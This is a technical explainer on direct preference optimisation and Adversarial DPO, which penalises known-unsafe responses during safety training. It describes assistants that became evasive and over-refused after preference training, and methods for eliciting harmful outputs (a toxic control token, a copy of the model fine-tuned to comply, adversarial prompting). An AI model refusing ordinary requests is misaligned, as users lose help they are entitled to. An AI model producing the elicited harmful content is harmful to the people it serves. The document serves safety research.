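# Unsafe responses as negative examples in preference optimisation

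## Preference training and what a single label leaves out

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give responses like the better one. Developers use it to turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. One branch of this work also uses responses already known to be harmful, which the training penalises for being harmful as well as for losing a comparison. Kim and Lee (2024) proposed the best-known early version in *Adversarial DPO*, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists it among several safety-focused variants of the basic method.

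### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers add natural logarithms instead. Fifty tokens at probability one half each have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, or a log-probability of about −35. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It is usually written π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response always raises the probability of at least one other.

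After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers begin supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and raise the log-probability of those answers. This stage contains only examples to imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for the next stage, which uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better answer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1.

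Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn a high score, minus a penalty for drifting. The penalty compares the policy with a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before preference training:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The second reason is a concern about variety, which predates any special treatment of unsafe responses.

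### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. The trick is a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But solve the equation for the reward and it becomes

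r(x,y) = β × log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The remaining terms depend only on the policy and the reference model, and because both are easy to evaluate, the policy can serve as its own reward model.

Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The *margin* is how much more the policy has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the reference model:

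margin = [log π(y_c|x) − log π_ref(y_c|x)] − [log π(y_r|x) − log π_ref(y_r|x)]

The DPO loss, averaged over all pairs in the data, is

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

A large positive margin makes the loss small. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it is the same whether the chosen response falls by 5 and the rejected one falls by 15, or the chosen response rises by 10 and the rejected one doesn't change.

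The gradient shows what a training step does. With ∇ for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest,

∇ loss = −β × σ(−β × margin) × [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−β × margin) weights the pair, and it shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight starts at 0.5, because the policy and the reference model are identical and the margin is 0. At a margin of 10 the weight is 0.27, and at 50 it is below 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. A pair that the policy has in the wrong order, with a margin of −10, has a weight of 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

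The source of the responses also matters. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, which makes them *on-policy*, meaning sampled from the model being trained. This is strictly true only at the first step, because training then moves the policy away from the reference model. Reusing a public collection takes less work, but its responses are *off-policy*, meaning they come from elsewhere, and the model might never have produced them. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the collection's chosen responses. The distinction matters for unsafe examples because there may be little to gain from penalising a sentence the model would never have written. Kim and Lee start from a similar hypothesis, that the model learns more from harmful responses within its own range than from those outside it.

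### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop. A useful answer suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and, if nothing changes, ringing the council. An evasive answer is "I'm not sure I can help with that." An unsafe answer recommends putting a sleeping tablet in the dog's food.

An annotator will prefer the useful answer both to the evasive one and to the one suggesting the sleeping tablet. The training data records each comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. At the first step, DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5, although one rejected answer is only evasive and the other could kill an animal. Later weights depend only on the margin, so training never corrects for this difference in harm.

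*Rejected* and *unsafe* are different properties. A response is rejected when it loses a comparison, and it may still be harmless. Whether a response is unsafe doesn't depend on what it was compared with, so an unsafe response can be the preferred one.

If the annotator must choose between the sleeping tablet and "I'm not sure I can help with that", with no useful answer available, either choice trains the model in a way no developer wants. When the instructions ask for the more helpful response, the sleeping tablet has a fair chance of winning because it at least addresses the barking, and DPO will then make the model more likely to recommend it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *BSO* that data that teach helpfulness can reward unsafe behaviour whenever the preferred response is harmful. When the instructions ask for the less harmful response, "I'm not sure I can help with that"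 wins, and DPO will make the model more likely to respond that way.

### What real labels contain

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, at the AI company Anthropic, of preference training that taught models to be evasive. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better response. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful output and picked the *more harmful* response, so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly. The second set showed many responses to avoid but little of what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Earlier versions of the trained models gave the same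 exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

In this literature, evasiveness means avoiding a prompt with a stock phrase instead of answering or rebutting it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper, traced the earlier assistant's evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded it as a response to harmful inputs. Bai and colleagues remarked that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

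The first Anthropic study also tested how well judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness agree. Preference models (reward models, in the terms used above) trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true, so the two orderings are partly opposed. A single label can still be useful, because models trained on a mixture of both sets learned both, and larger models did so more easily.

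One later audit, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), used an AI judge to classify responses in two popular collections as safe or unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. In one pair, the user asks for a senator's home address. The rejected response is a polite refusal, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" In Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge rated 82.2% of the *chosen* responses unsafe. This is because the label marks the safer of two responses, and both are often unsafe.

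Those percentages depend on one judge and its definition of harm. Human labels in a related collection give a lower but still high figure. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that 45% of preferred responses in the BeaverTails data are harmful.

Using expert raters does not remove the problem either. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between two medical answers and to rate each for harmlessness. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the preferred answer was rated no higher for harmlessness than the other, so the choice did not indicate a less harmful answer. Most of these were ties, which may only mean that both answers were fine; the preferred answer was rated strictly worse in just 4.0%. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did.

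Researchers have not settled on how to choose the rejected response. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses the most harmful candidate if any candidate is unsafe, and otherwise the one with the worst trade-off between safety and helpfulness. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a data set for models that also read images, collects answers to each query from nine models. The answer with the best combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response is drawn at random from the other eight. The "rejected" label can therefore cover both dangerous answers and decent ones that scored lower than the chosen response.

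One remedy is to clean the data. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), noisy or flipped labels can distort what DPO learns, and practitioners typically use the method only with carefully sanitised data. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In the remaining pairs, the rejected response is always the unsafe one. But this filter also removes pairs that compare a useful answer with an evasive one, since both are safe. In the dog example, that was the only pair that would have taught the model not to be evasive.

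### Marking the unsafe response

The alternative is to keep the comparisons and add the missing information: mark the responses that are unsafe, and penalise them for being unsafe.

People seem able to judge whether a single response is safe. For *BeaverTails* (2023), crowdworkers labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, and separately ranked responses by helpfulness and by harmlessness. They agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but on which of two responses was more harmless only 60.91% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging whether a response is harmful looks much easier than judging which of two is less harmful, yet DPO normally receives only the second kind of judgement.

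Some evidence suggests that separate labels also help in training. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, compared models trained on one overall preference with models trained on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the newest of their three base models, the trained version beat its starting point on harmlessness 86.8% of the time with the single preference and 92.5% with separate judgements. On helpfulness, the figures were 82.5% and 87.8%. For the oldest, the harmlessness gain was negligible (86.1% against 86.5%). The two approaches also used different training algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

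Kim and Lee argue for Adversarial DPO from the same gap, which they call "potential ambiguity in the criteria for chosen and rejected labels". They suggest that when the criteria are unclear, a policy can do fairly well on most pairs by drifting towards bland replies that are never badly wrong. An explicit penalty on unsafe responses would give training something clear to avoid and remove the incentive for blandness. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture.

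It yields two claims that experiments can test, that the trained model produces less harmful output and that its responses keep their variety. The second is harder to check because variety and evasiveness are separate properties. A model can refuse in many different wordings, or it can answer every question directly and give nearly the same answer each time.

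## How unsafe responses are obtained

To penalise unsafe responses, developers need examples of them, ideally one for each training prompt. A model that already behaves well produces few, because it refuses most harmful requests. Developers therefore teach the model to write unsafe responses on request, train a second copy to write them, get them from existing models with adversarial prompts, or take them from human-labelled datasets.

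### A control token

A control token is a marker added to the input that indicates which kind of response the model should give. Kim and Lee use [TOXIC]. They fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on two kinds of dialogue. The ordinary dialogues come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The others, about 8,000, come from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a collection in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Kim and Lee keep a dialogue from it only if the bot spoke last and a crowdworker labelled that reply unsafe. They mark these dialogues with the token, so the model learns to write unsafe replies when the token is present and ordinary ones when it is absent.

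The same weights now produce two distributions, π(y|x) without the token and π(y|x, token) with it. Kim and Lee call the second one the inner toxic model. To build the preference data, they take Anthropic dialogues that they held back from fine-tuning, remove the final response and sample three new ones. They sample two without the token, at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, and one with the token, at 1.5. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a next token has a 10% chance and the only alternative has 90%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the 10% to about 19%. A larger chat version of Llama 2 then labels each of the two responses sampled without the token as chosen or rejected, and Kim and Lee drop the dialogue if both get the same label. They use the third response as the unsafe one.

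This requires only one extra sample per prompt, and nobody has to read the result. But the labelling model doesn't check the third response, so the only evidence that it is unsafe is the token used to generate it. Many of Anthropic's prompts are ordinary requests for help, and if the token produces a harmless answer to one of them, training will penalise that answer.

Kim and Lee also reason that the toxic replies come from the same distribution as the normal ones, because the same weights produce both. This doesn't follow, because a reply that is likely after the token may be very unlikely without it. Penalising unlikely replies has side effects, which a later section covers. The fine-tuned model can also write toxic replies, and Kim and Lee warn that users could trigger them by accident.

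### A separate copy of the model

Developers can obtain unsafe responses by training a copy of the model to write them, which leaves the model they mean to release unchanged. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train the copy on a small existing set of harmful requests with harmful answers. The copy then answers further requests to enlarge the set. An aligned model writes the safe response for each pair, and the researchers check the pairs by hand.

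A copy of the model that complies with harmful requests has the same pre-trained knowledge as the model in training, so its answers should resemble what a successful attack would draw out of that model. The copy needs to be guarded until the data have been generated, after which the developer can delete it.

The extra training also moves the copy away from the original, so its responses are only roughly on-policy, and they probably take on the style and subjects of the small set it learned from. Checking responses by hand catches harmless ones, which Kim and Lee's procedure misses, but it limits how far the method can scale.

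### Adversarial prompts and a classifier

Developers can also obtain unsafe responses through prompting, without changing a model's weights. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, describes a data set built this way. For each harmful prompt, the rejected response is an unsafe output, which the developers get either by wording the request adversarially or by asking directly and keeping the outputs that a safety classifier flags. The chosen response is a safe reply suited to the subject; for a prompt about self-harm, it may point to a suicide prevention helpline. Five open models generate candidates for both the chosen and rejected responses, filters remove the unsuitable ones, and NVIDIA draws one pair per prompt at random from the rest.

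For harmless prompts, the roles are reversed. The chosen response is an ordinary answer that passes the classifier, and the rejected response is a needless refusal, which the developers produce by instructing a model to refuse. In the dog example from the previous section, "I'm not sure I can help with that" would be the rejected response. Without these pairs, a model could do well on all the safety data by refusing everything, because refusals would appear only as chosen responses. Including them means the model has to take account of what the user asked. However, the data has no pairs in which a thoughtful refusal of a harmful request is preferred to a curt one, so it does little to reduce evasiveness on harmful prompts, where Kim and Lee were most concerned about it.

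A harmful response that the classifier misses can end up on the chosen side, and a harmless one that it flags by mistake goes on the rejected side. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools in 2024 against the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. Its predecessor caught 59% of the unsafe items, and OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5%. The tools define harm differently, which explains some of the spread, but the choice of tool would still greatly change the filtered data set.

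NVIDIA uses these pairs, along with other preference data, to train a reward model instead of using them for DPO. The reward model then scores Nemotron's responses during reinforcement learning, so the unsafe responses affect the policy only indirectly. It also matters less that other models wrote the unsafe responses, because the reward model scores responses rather than generating them.

### Human-labelled collections

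*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) introduced the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Crowdworkers chat with a bot, try to draw offensive replies from it, and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. For each unsafe reply, they also guess how many people would find it unsafe, from almost nobody to more than half the population. The dataset contains mistakes that models actually make, because the bots wrote the offensive messages, whereas in earlier adversarial data people wrote them to fool a classifier.

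Researchers still use the collection, and *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the data sets for a public research challenge on judging chatbots. Its bots date from 2020, though, and a current model may fail in quite different ways. Kim and Lee select dialogues by the safe-or-unsafe label alone, so a reply that few people would mind can count as much as one that would offend most people.

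PKU-SafeRLHF is much larger, with safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs over 44,600 prompts. It sorts the unsafe pairs into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help to put right, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. Language models wrote over three quarters of the prompts. The responses come from small Llama-based models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues sampled one response at default settings and ten at a higher temperature, threw out garbled text and kept responses that differed from one another. More than 28 annotators then labelled the responses with help from an AI model.

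The collection remains a standard choice. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) used it to train models from eight families, including Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, so most of them were trained on unsafe responses from unrelated models. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, which may have brought its style closer to that of the models that generated the data. But they doubt that fine-tuning on a collection's preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues proposed, solves the mismatch.

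A label also depends on the definition of harm used to assign it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label applies to the response, so a harmless answer to a harmful question counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined PKU-SafeRLHF labels that changed under a different rubric. Most of the changes involved borderline answers that neutrally stated facts relevant to some harm, and these answers counted as assistance under the new rubric.

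### Which labels to trust

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, argue that people's labels are more reliable for unsafe responses than for preferred ones. They report that a toxicity classifier flagged 33.88% of the preferred responses in Anthropic's data and 8.03% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. The Perspective API, which mainly detects explicit abuse, flagged only 4.04% and 1.58%.

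PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels give a much higher figure. Both responses are unsafe in 47.08% of its pairs, so at least that share of the preferred responses is unsafe. In another 37.24%, only the preferred response is safe, and DPO can learn from these pairs to favour safe responses, as intended. Including the figure from Kumar and colleagues' audit, estimates for this collection range from under 2% to over 80%. The studies may have selected their pairs differently, but much of the spread must come from differences in what the judges classify as harmful.

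The main evidence on unsafe responses comes from a training comparison by Duan and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with DPO on several versions of the data and scored its responses with a harmfulness model, where lower scores are better. Before DPO, the model scored 1.36. Training on about 14,000 human-labelled pairs lowered the score to −1.02, and training on the same number of machine-written pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 lowered it to −0.73. When the researchers kept the human-labelled unsafe responses but replaced the preferred ones with the model's own output, the score fell to −2.97, close to the −3.16 from training on the full collection of some 300,000 pairs.

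Replacing the human-preferred responses clearly helped. It is less clear that the human-labelled unsafe responses are the reason their version outperformed the one with GPT-3.5 labels. Their version has eleven preferred responses for each unsafe one, while the GPT-3.5 version has only one, and the researchers sampled those eleven with instructions such as to avoid harmful content. Having more and better preferred responses could explain the result.

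A direct check also gives little reason to trust the unsafe labels. The toxicity classifier flagged 46.65% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe, compared with 40.71% of the whole collection. Either the classifier misses more than half of the unsafe responses or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse noise in the negative labels. The annotators' higher agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails is better evidence that the labels are reliable.

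### The model's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

There are two reasons to expect a model to learn more from unsafe responses that it would produce itself. First, as discussed in the previous section, penalising a response that the model would almost never give changes little for users, unless the model also becomes less likely to give similar answers. Second, if one author wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the policy can reduce the loss by learning to tell the authors apart. Kim and Lee adopted the hypothesis that a model learns more from its own responses but did not test it, since all their toxic responses came from the model itself.

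Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, come closest to a test. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and varied the source of the responses. They then tested each model on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five harm scores. The table averages the results over the six models.

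| Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, scored best by a reward model | Model's own, scored worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Preferred by people, from the collection | Rejected by people, from the collection | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
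| Written by GPT-4o | Model's own, unscored | 54% | 30–66% |
| Written by a larger open model | Model's own, unscored | 55% | 33–69% |
| Preferred by people, from the collection | Model's own, unscored | 57% | 31–69% |

All six models had the lowest rate of unsafe responses when trained on pairs they had written entirely themselves, although with 100 test prompts a gap of a few points means little. The fairest comparison is with the two pools, because a reward model also picked the best and worst responses there. Mixing authors made the models less safe but barely changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

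Self-written rejected responses are clearly not enough, since the three worst results also used them. Wang and colleagues attribute those results to the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, a simple linear classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. The large margins left almost no weight on each pair, so the models could learn little more about safety. The researchers tried to remove the distinguishing cue from the version with human-preferred responses, where one model had an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, cleaning up the formatting gave 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 53%. The cue that the models exploit is still unknown. Pairs that the classifier could hardly separate also gave poor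 results, and the safest models came from data that was moderately hard to separate.

One pair of results goes against the hypothesis. In two versions, the chosen responses are the ones people preferred, and only the rejected responses differ. The mean attack success rate was 26% with rejected responses from the collection, which other models wrote, and 57% with the model's own. The rate was higher with self-written responses for all six models. This evidence is inconclusive because nobody had judged the self-written responses to be unsafe, or even worse than the chosen ones. The models had already had some safety fine-tuning, so many of their responses were probably harmless, while the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF often are not. The comparison does suggest that a reliably labelled response from another model can be a more useful negative example than an unlabelled one from the model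 being trained.

The ranking also depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, pairs from the pool of eleven models did at least as well as self-written pairs for every model trained. The newer of the two Mistral models, trained on its own responses, omitted the refusal phrases 68% of the time, yet only 3% of its responses got the worst harm score. It seems to have learned to respond harmlessly without using those phrases, which is closer to what Kim and Lee wanted than a rise in refusals would be.

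NVIDIA tried using on-policy negatives to correct a different fault, in which the model called software tools it did not have. Nemotron generated 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, and the developers marked any solution containing such a call as rejected. Fifty steps of DPO cut these calls from 8.33% to 0.7% on a hard science test, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. NVIDIA left this stage out of the released model because reinforcement learning did about as well. On-policy negatives evidently work when a program can detect the fault with certainty, but NVIDIA did not compare them with negatives from other sources.

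Two studies take up the same issue for the safe responses that a model learns to imitate. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a reasoning model writes its own safety examples and a guard model keeps the safe ones, so there is no need to copy a stronger teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that after training on such data, a model's word-by-word predictions are still far from those the same model makes when given a safety instruction. It proposes correcting the model on text that the model writes during training. Kim and Lee's method may have a similar limitation, because it samples unsafe responses once, before preference training, and reuses them for four passes while the policy changes.

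## Adding an unsafe response to the preference loss

A developer who has an unsafe response for every prompt still has to decide how the loss should use it. One option is to pair it with the chosen response and train on that pair alongside the ordinary one. Kim and Lee do something similar, but they add the new pair's margin to the ordinary pair's and apply the logistic function to the sum, so each prompt and its three responses produce a single loss. The formula is only slightly longer than DPO's, but it makes how much the model learns from one pair depend on the other pair's margin.

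### From the usual objective to two margins

Besides the policy π and the reference model π_ref, the derivation uses a third model, π_tox, which is the reference model with the toxic control token in its input.

Kim and Lee subtract a second expression from the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. Leaving out the prompt x, the whole objective is

[average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − [average of p(y_u) − γ × KL(π ‖ π_tox)]

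Here y_u is an unsafe response written by π_tox, p is a penalty for unsafe responses, and γ sets the strength of the new part. The two minus signs in the second bracket cancel, so distance from the toxic model improves the policy's score. The policy is meant to earn a high reward, stay near the reference model, avoid the penalty and move away from the toxic model.

As in DPO, the next step is to express the reward and the penalty through the policy itself. Kim and Lee arrive at

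r(y) − p(y_u) = β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − γ × log[π(y_u) / π_tox(y_u)]

The first logarithm measures how much training has raised response y. The second compares the unsafe response's current probability with its probability when the token is present. Not every step on the way to this equation is valid, but the loss that they build from it is well defined in any case. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it is

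loss = −log σ(R_β + R_γ)

R_β = β × {[log π(y_c) − log π_ref(y_c)] − [log π(y_r) − log π_ref(y_r)]}

R_γ = γ × {[log π(y_c) − log π_tox(y_c)] − [log π(y_u) − log π_tox(y_u)]}

R_β is β times the ordinary margin, so setting γ to zero gives DPO. R_γ has the same form, with the unsafe response in place of the rejected one and the toxic model in place of the reference model. The chosen response appears in both terms, as the better answer in R_β and as the non-toxic answer in R_γ. Kim and Lee got their best results with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, and their best DPO model used β = 0.9.

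### One weight for both comparisons

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Training doesn't change the frozen models, so only the log π terms contribute to the gradient:

∇ loss = −w × [(β + γ) × ∇ log π(y_c) − β × ∇ log π(y_r) − γ × ∇ log π(y_u)]

w = σ(−(R_β + R_γ))

A training step therefore pushes the chosen response up with strength β + γ, the rejected response down with strength β, and the unsafe response down with strength γ. At Kim and Lee's settings, these strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

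A larger γ therefore also strengthens the push towards the chosen response, so γ does not control only the penalty. The method also pushes harder against a merely rejected response than against an unsafe one, which is surprising because it was designed to single out unsafe responses. It guarantees that every prompt comes with a response meant to be unsafe, but it does not treat that response as worse than an ordinary rejected one.

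The strengths also cancel (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0), so the loss stays the same if all three log-probabilities fall by the same amount, as with DPO.

The weight w multiplies all three pushes. *LSC-DPO* (2026) treats the corresponding factor in DPO as a learning signal, which fades as the policy learns the pair. In Adversarial DPO, the signal for one comparison can also fade because the policy has a large margin on the other. The table shows the shared weight for some values of R_β and R_γ, next to the weight each comparison would have in a separate loss.

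| R_β | R_γ | Shared weight | Ordinary pair alone | Unsafe pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.73 |

When R_β is −1 and R_γ is 5, training has moved the policy the wrong way on the ordinary pair. DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.73, but adversarial DPO gives it about a fortieth of that because the chosen response is already far ahead of the unsafe one. The last row is worse for safety, since a large margin over a harmless rejected response almost eliminates the penalty on the unsafe one.

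The loss gives the two criteria separate terms but lets success on one offset failure on the other. That might be acceptable if the aim were only a good total, and leaving well-separated triples alone limits how far the policy drifts. But the offsetting fits less well with Kim and Lee's argument for treating safety as a distinct criterion. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), by contrast, adds its penalty to the DPO loss as a separate term.

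### The weight at the start of training

R_β is zero at the first step, like the margin in DPO. R_γ is usually nonzero at that step, because π_tox has the token in its input and the policy does not.

Take the neighbour's dog again, with invented log-probabilities for the useful answer and for the one recommending a sleeping tablet:

| | Useful answer (chosen) | Sleeping tablet (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
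| Without the token | −40 | −60 |
| With the token | −50 | −45 |

The policy starts 10 above the toxic model on the chosen response and 15 below it on the unsafe one. With γ = 0.2,

R_γ = 0.2 × [10 − (−15)] = 5

and the weight is σ(−5), or about 0.007. This is one seventy-fifth of DPO's starting weight of 0.5. Multiplied by the strengths above, it leaves a push of 0.0033 on the chosen response, 0.0020 on the rejected one and 0.0013 on the unsafe one. DPO with the same β of 0.3 would start with 0.15 on each of its two responses.

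The size of this effect depends on how far the token shifts the balance between the two responses. If the shift were 10 instead of 25, R_γ would start at 2 and the weight would be 0.12. If it were 50, the weight would be about 0.00005. So the better the token works, the less the model learns from the responses generated with it, at least when the optimiser uses the gradient unchanged.

This should be the usual situation rather than a quirk of the chosen numbers. If π_tox writes the unsafe responses and π_ref writes the chosen ones, both at a temperature of 1.0 and with no selection between candidates, the average starting value of R_γ is exactly

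γ × [KL(π_tox ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_tox)]

Both divergences are zero or greater, and they grow as the token changes the output more. Kim and Lee's data meet neither of the formula's conditions, so it is only a rough guide to them. The value for an individual triple can also start below zero.

Two analyses of ordinary DPO describe the same mechanism. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, show that the reference model gives less weight to pairs that conflict with its own ranking. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's contribution as a constant offset for each example and warns that a reference model that ranks responses wrongly shrinks the gradients. A toxic reference model ranks responses wrongly by design. Because it is frozen, it affects only the weight of each pair, not the direction in which training pushes each response.

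Pan and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of reference model. They trained a model on the preference data, then used it as the reference while training the original model again. This raised scores by about 2.5 points on average on two instruction-following tests. The result suggests that a reference model consistent with the data can help, but it does not show that an inconsistent one does harm. The tests also did not measure safety.

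There is also a case for the low weight. In the dog example, the policy already prefers the useful answer by 20, so it has little to learn about the sleeping tablet, and a small weight limits the side effects of penalising an already unlikely response. But R_γ measures distance from the toxic model, not safety. If the policy instead preferred the unsafe answer by 10 and the toxic model preferred it by 35, R_γ would again be 0.2 × 25 = 5. The weight would again be 0.007, even though the policy would now be more likely to recommend the tablet than to give the useful answer.

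Triples with a small or negative R_γ get far more weight. Some contain harmful replies that the policy would write almost as readily without the token, and those are the most useful to penalise. Others may contain replies that aren't toxic despite the token. Kim and Lee print a training example in which the user asks how to make crystal meth. The response labelled toxic admits to having no experience with methamphetamines and offers to talk about psychedelic drugs instead, which is odd but hardly dangerous. If the policy would write that reply about as readily without the token, the loss will give it much more weight than a flagrantly harmful reply that the policy would write only with the token.

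### Could the low weight explain the reported stability?

Kim and Lee report that Adversarial DPO trains more stably than DPO, and they attribute this to the clearer criterion that the unsafe responses provide. Their evidence is a curve they call the KL divergence on chosen responses. It fell steadily for Adversarial DPO and rapidly for DPO, and was 0.06 for the best Adversarial DPO model and −2.0 for the best DPO model. A KL divergence is never negative, so they measured something else, presumably the average of log π(y_c) − log π_ref(y_c) over the chosen responses in the data. If so, the chosen responses hardly changed in probability under Adversarial DPO and became less likely under DPO.

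A low weight would produce this pattern even if the criterion were no clearer, because small gradients change the policy slowly and its log-probabilities stay close to their initial values. The best Adversarial DPO model needed four passes through the data and the best DPO model needed two, which also fits slower learning.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) offers a way to estimate the size of the effect. It models training on a pair as effectively over once the gradient with respect to the pair's margin falls below a small tolerance, which it estimates at roughly 0.0006 for one set of runs. With that tolerance and β = 0.3, learning about the ordinary pair stops when R_β + R_γ reaches about 6.2. This sum starts at 0 in DPO and at 5 in the dog example, which therefore has only 1.2 left to cover, about a fifth as much as DPO. A triple that started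 above 6.2 would contribute almost nothing to learning about the ordinary pair at any point. The tolerance comes from a different model, data set and learning rate, so these figures are only illustrative.

Part of DPO's rapid fall may come from its higher β rather than from the missing penalty. The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, and Kruzhilov found that initial gradients were proportional to β within about 2% over a twentyfold range. DPO's gradient against the rejected response starts at 0.45 with β = 0.9, while adversarial DPO's would start at 0.15 with β = 0.3, even if R_γ were zero. Kim and Lee also trained each model only once, so their curves don't show how much stability varies between runs.

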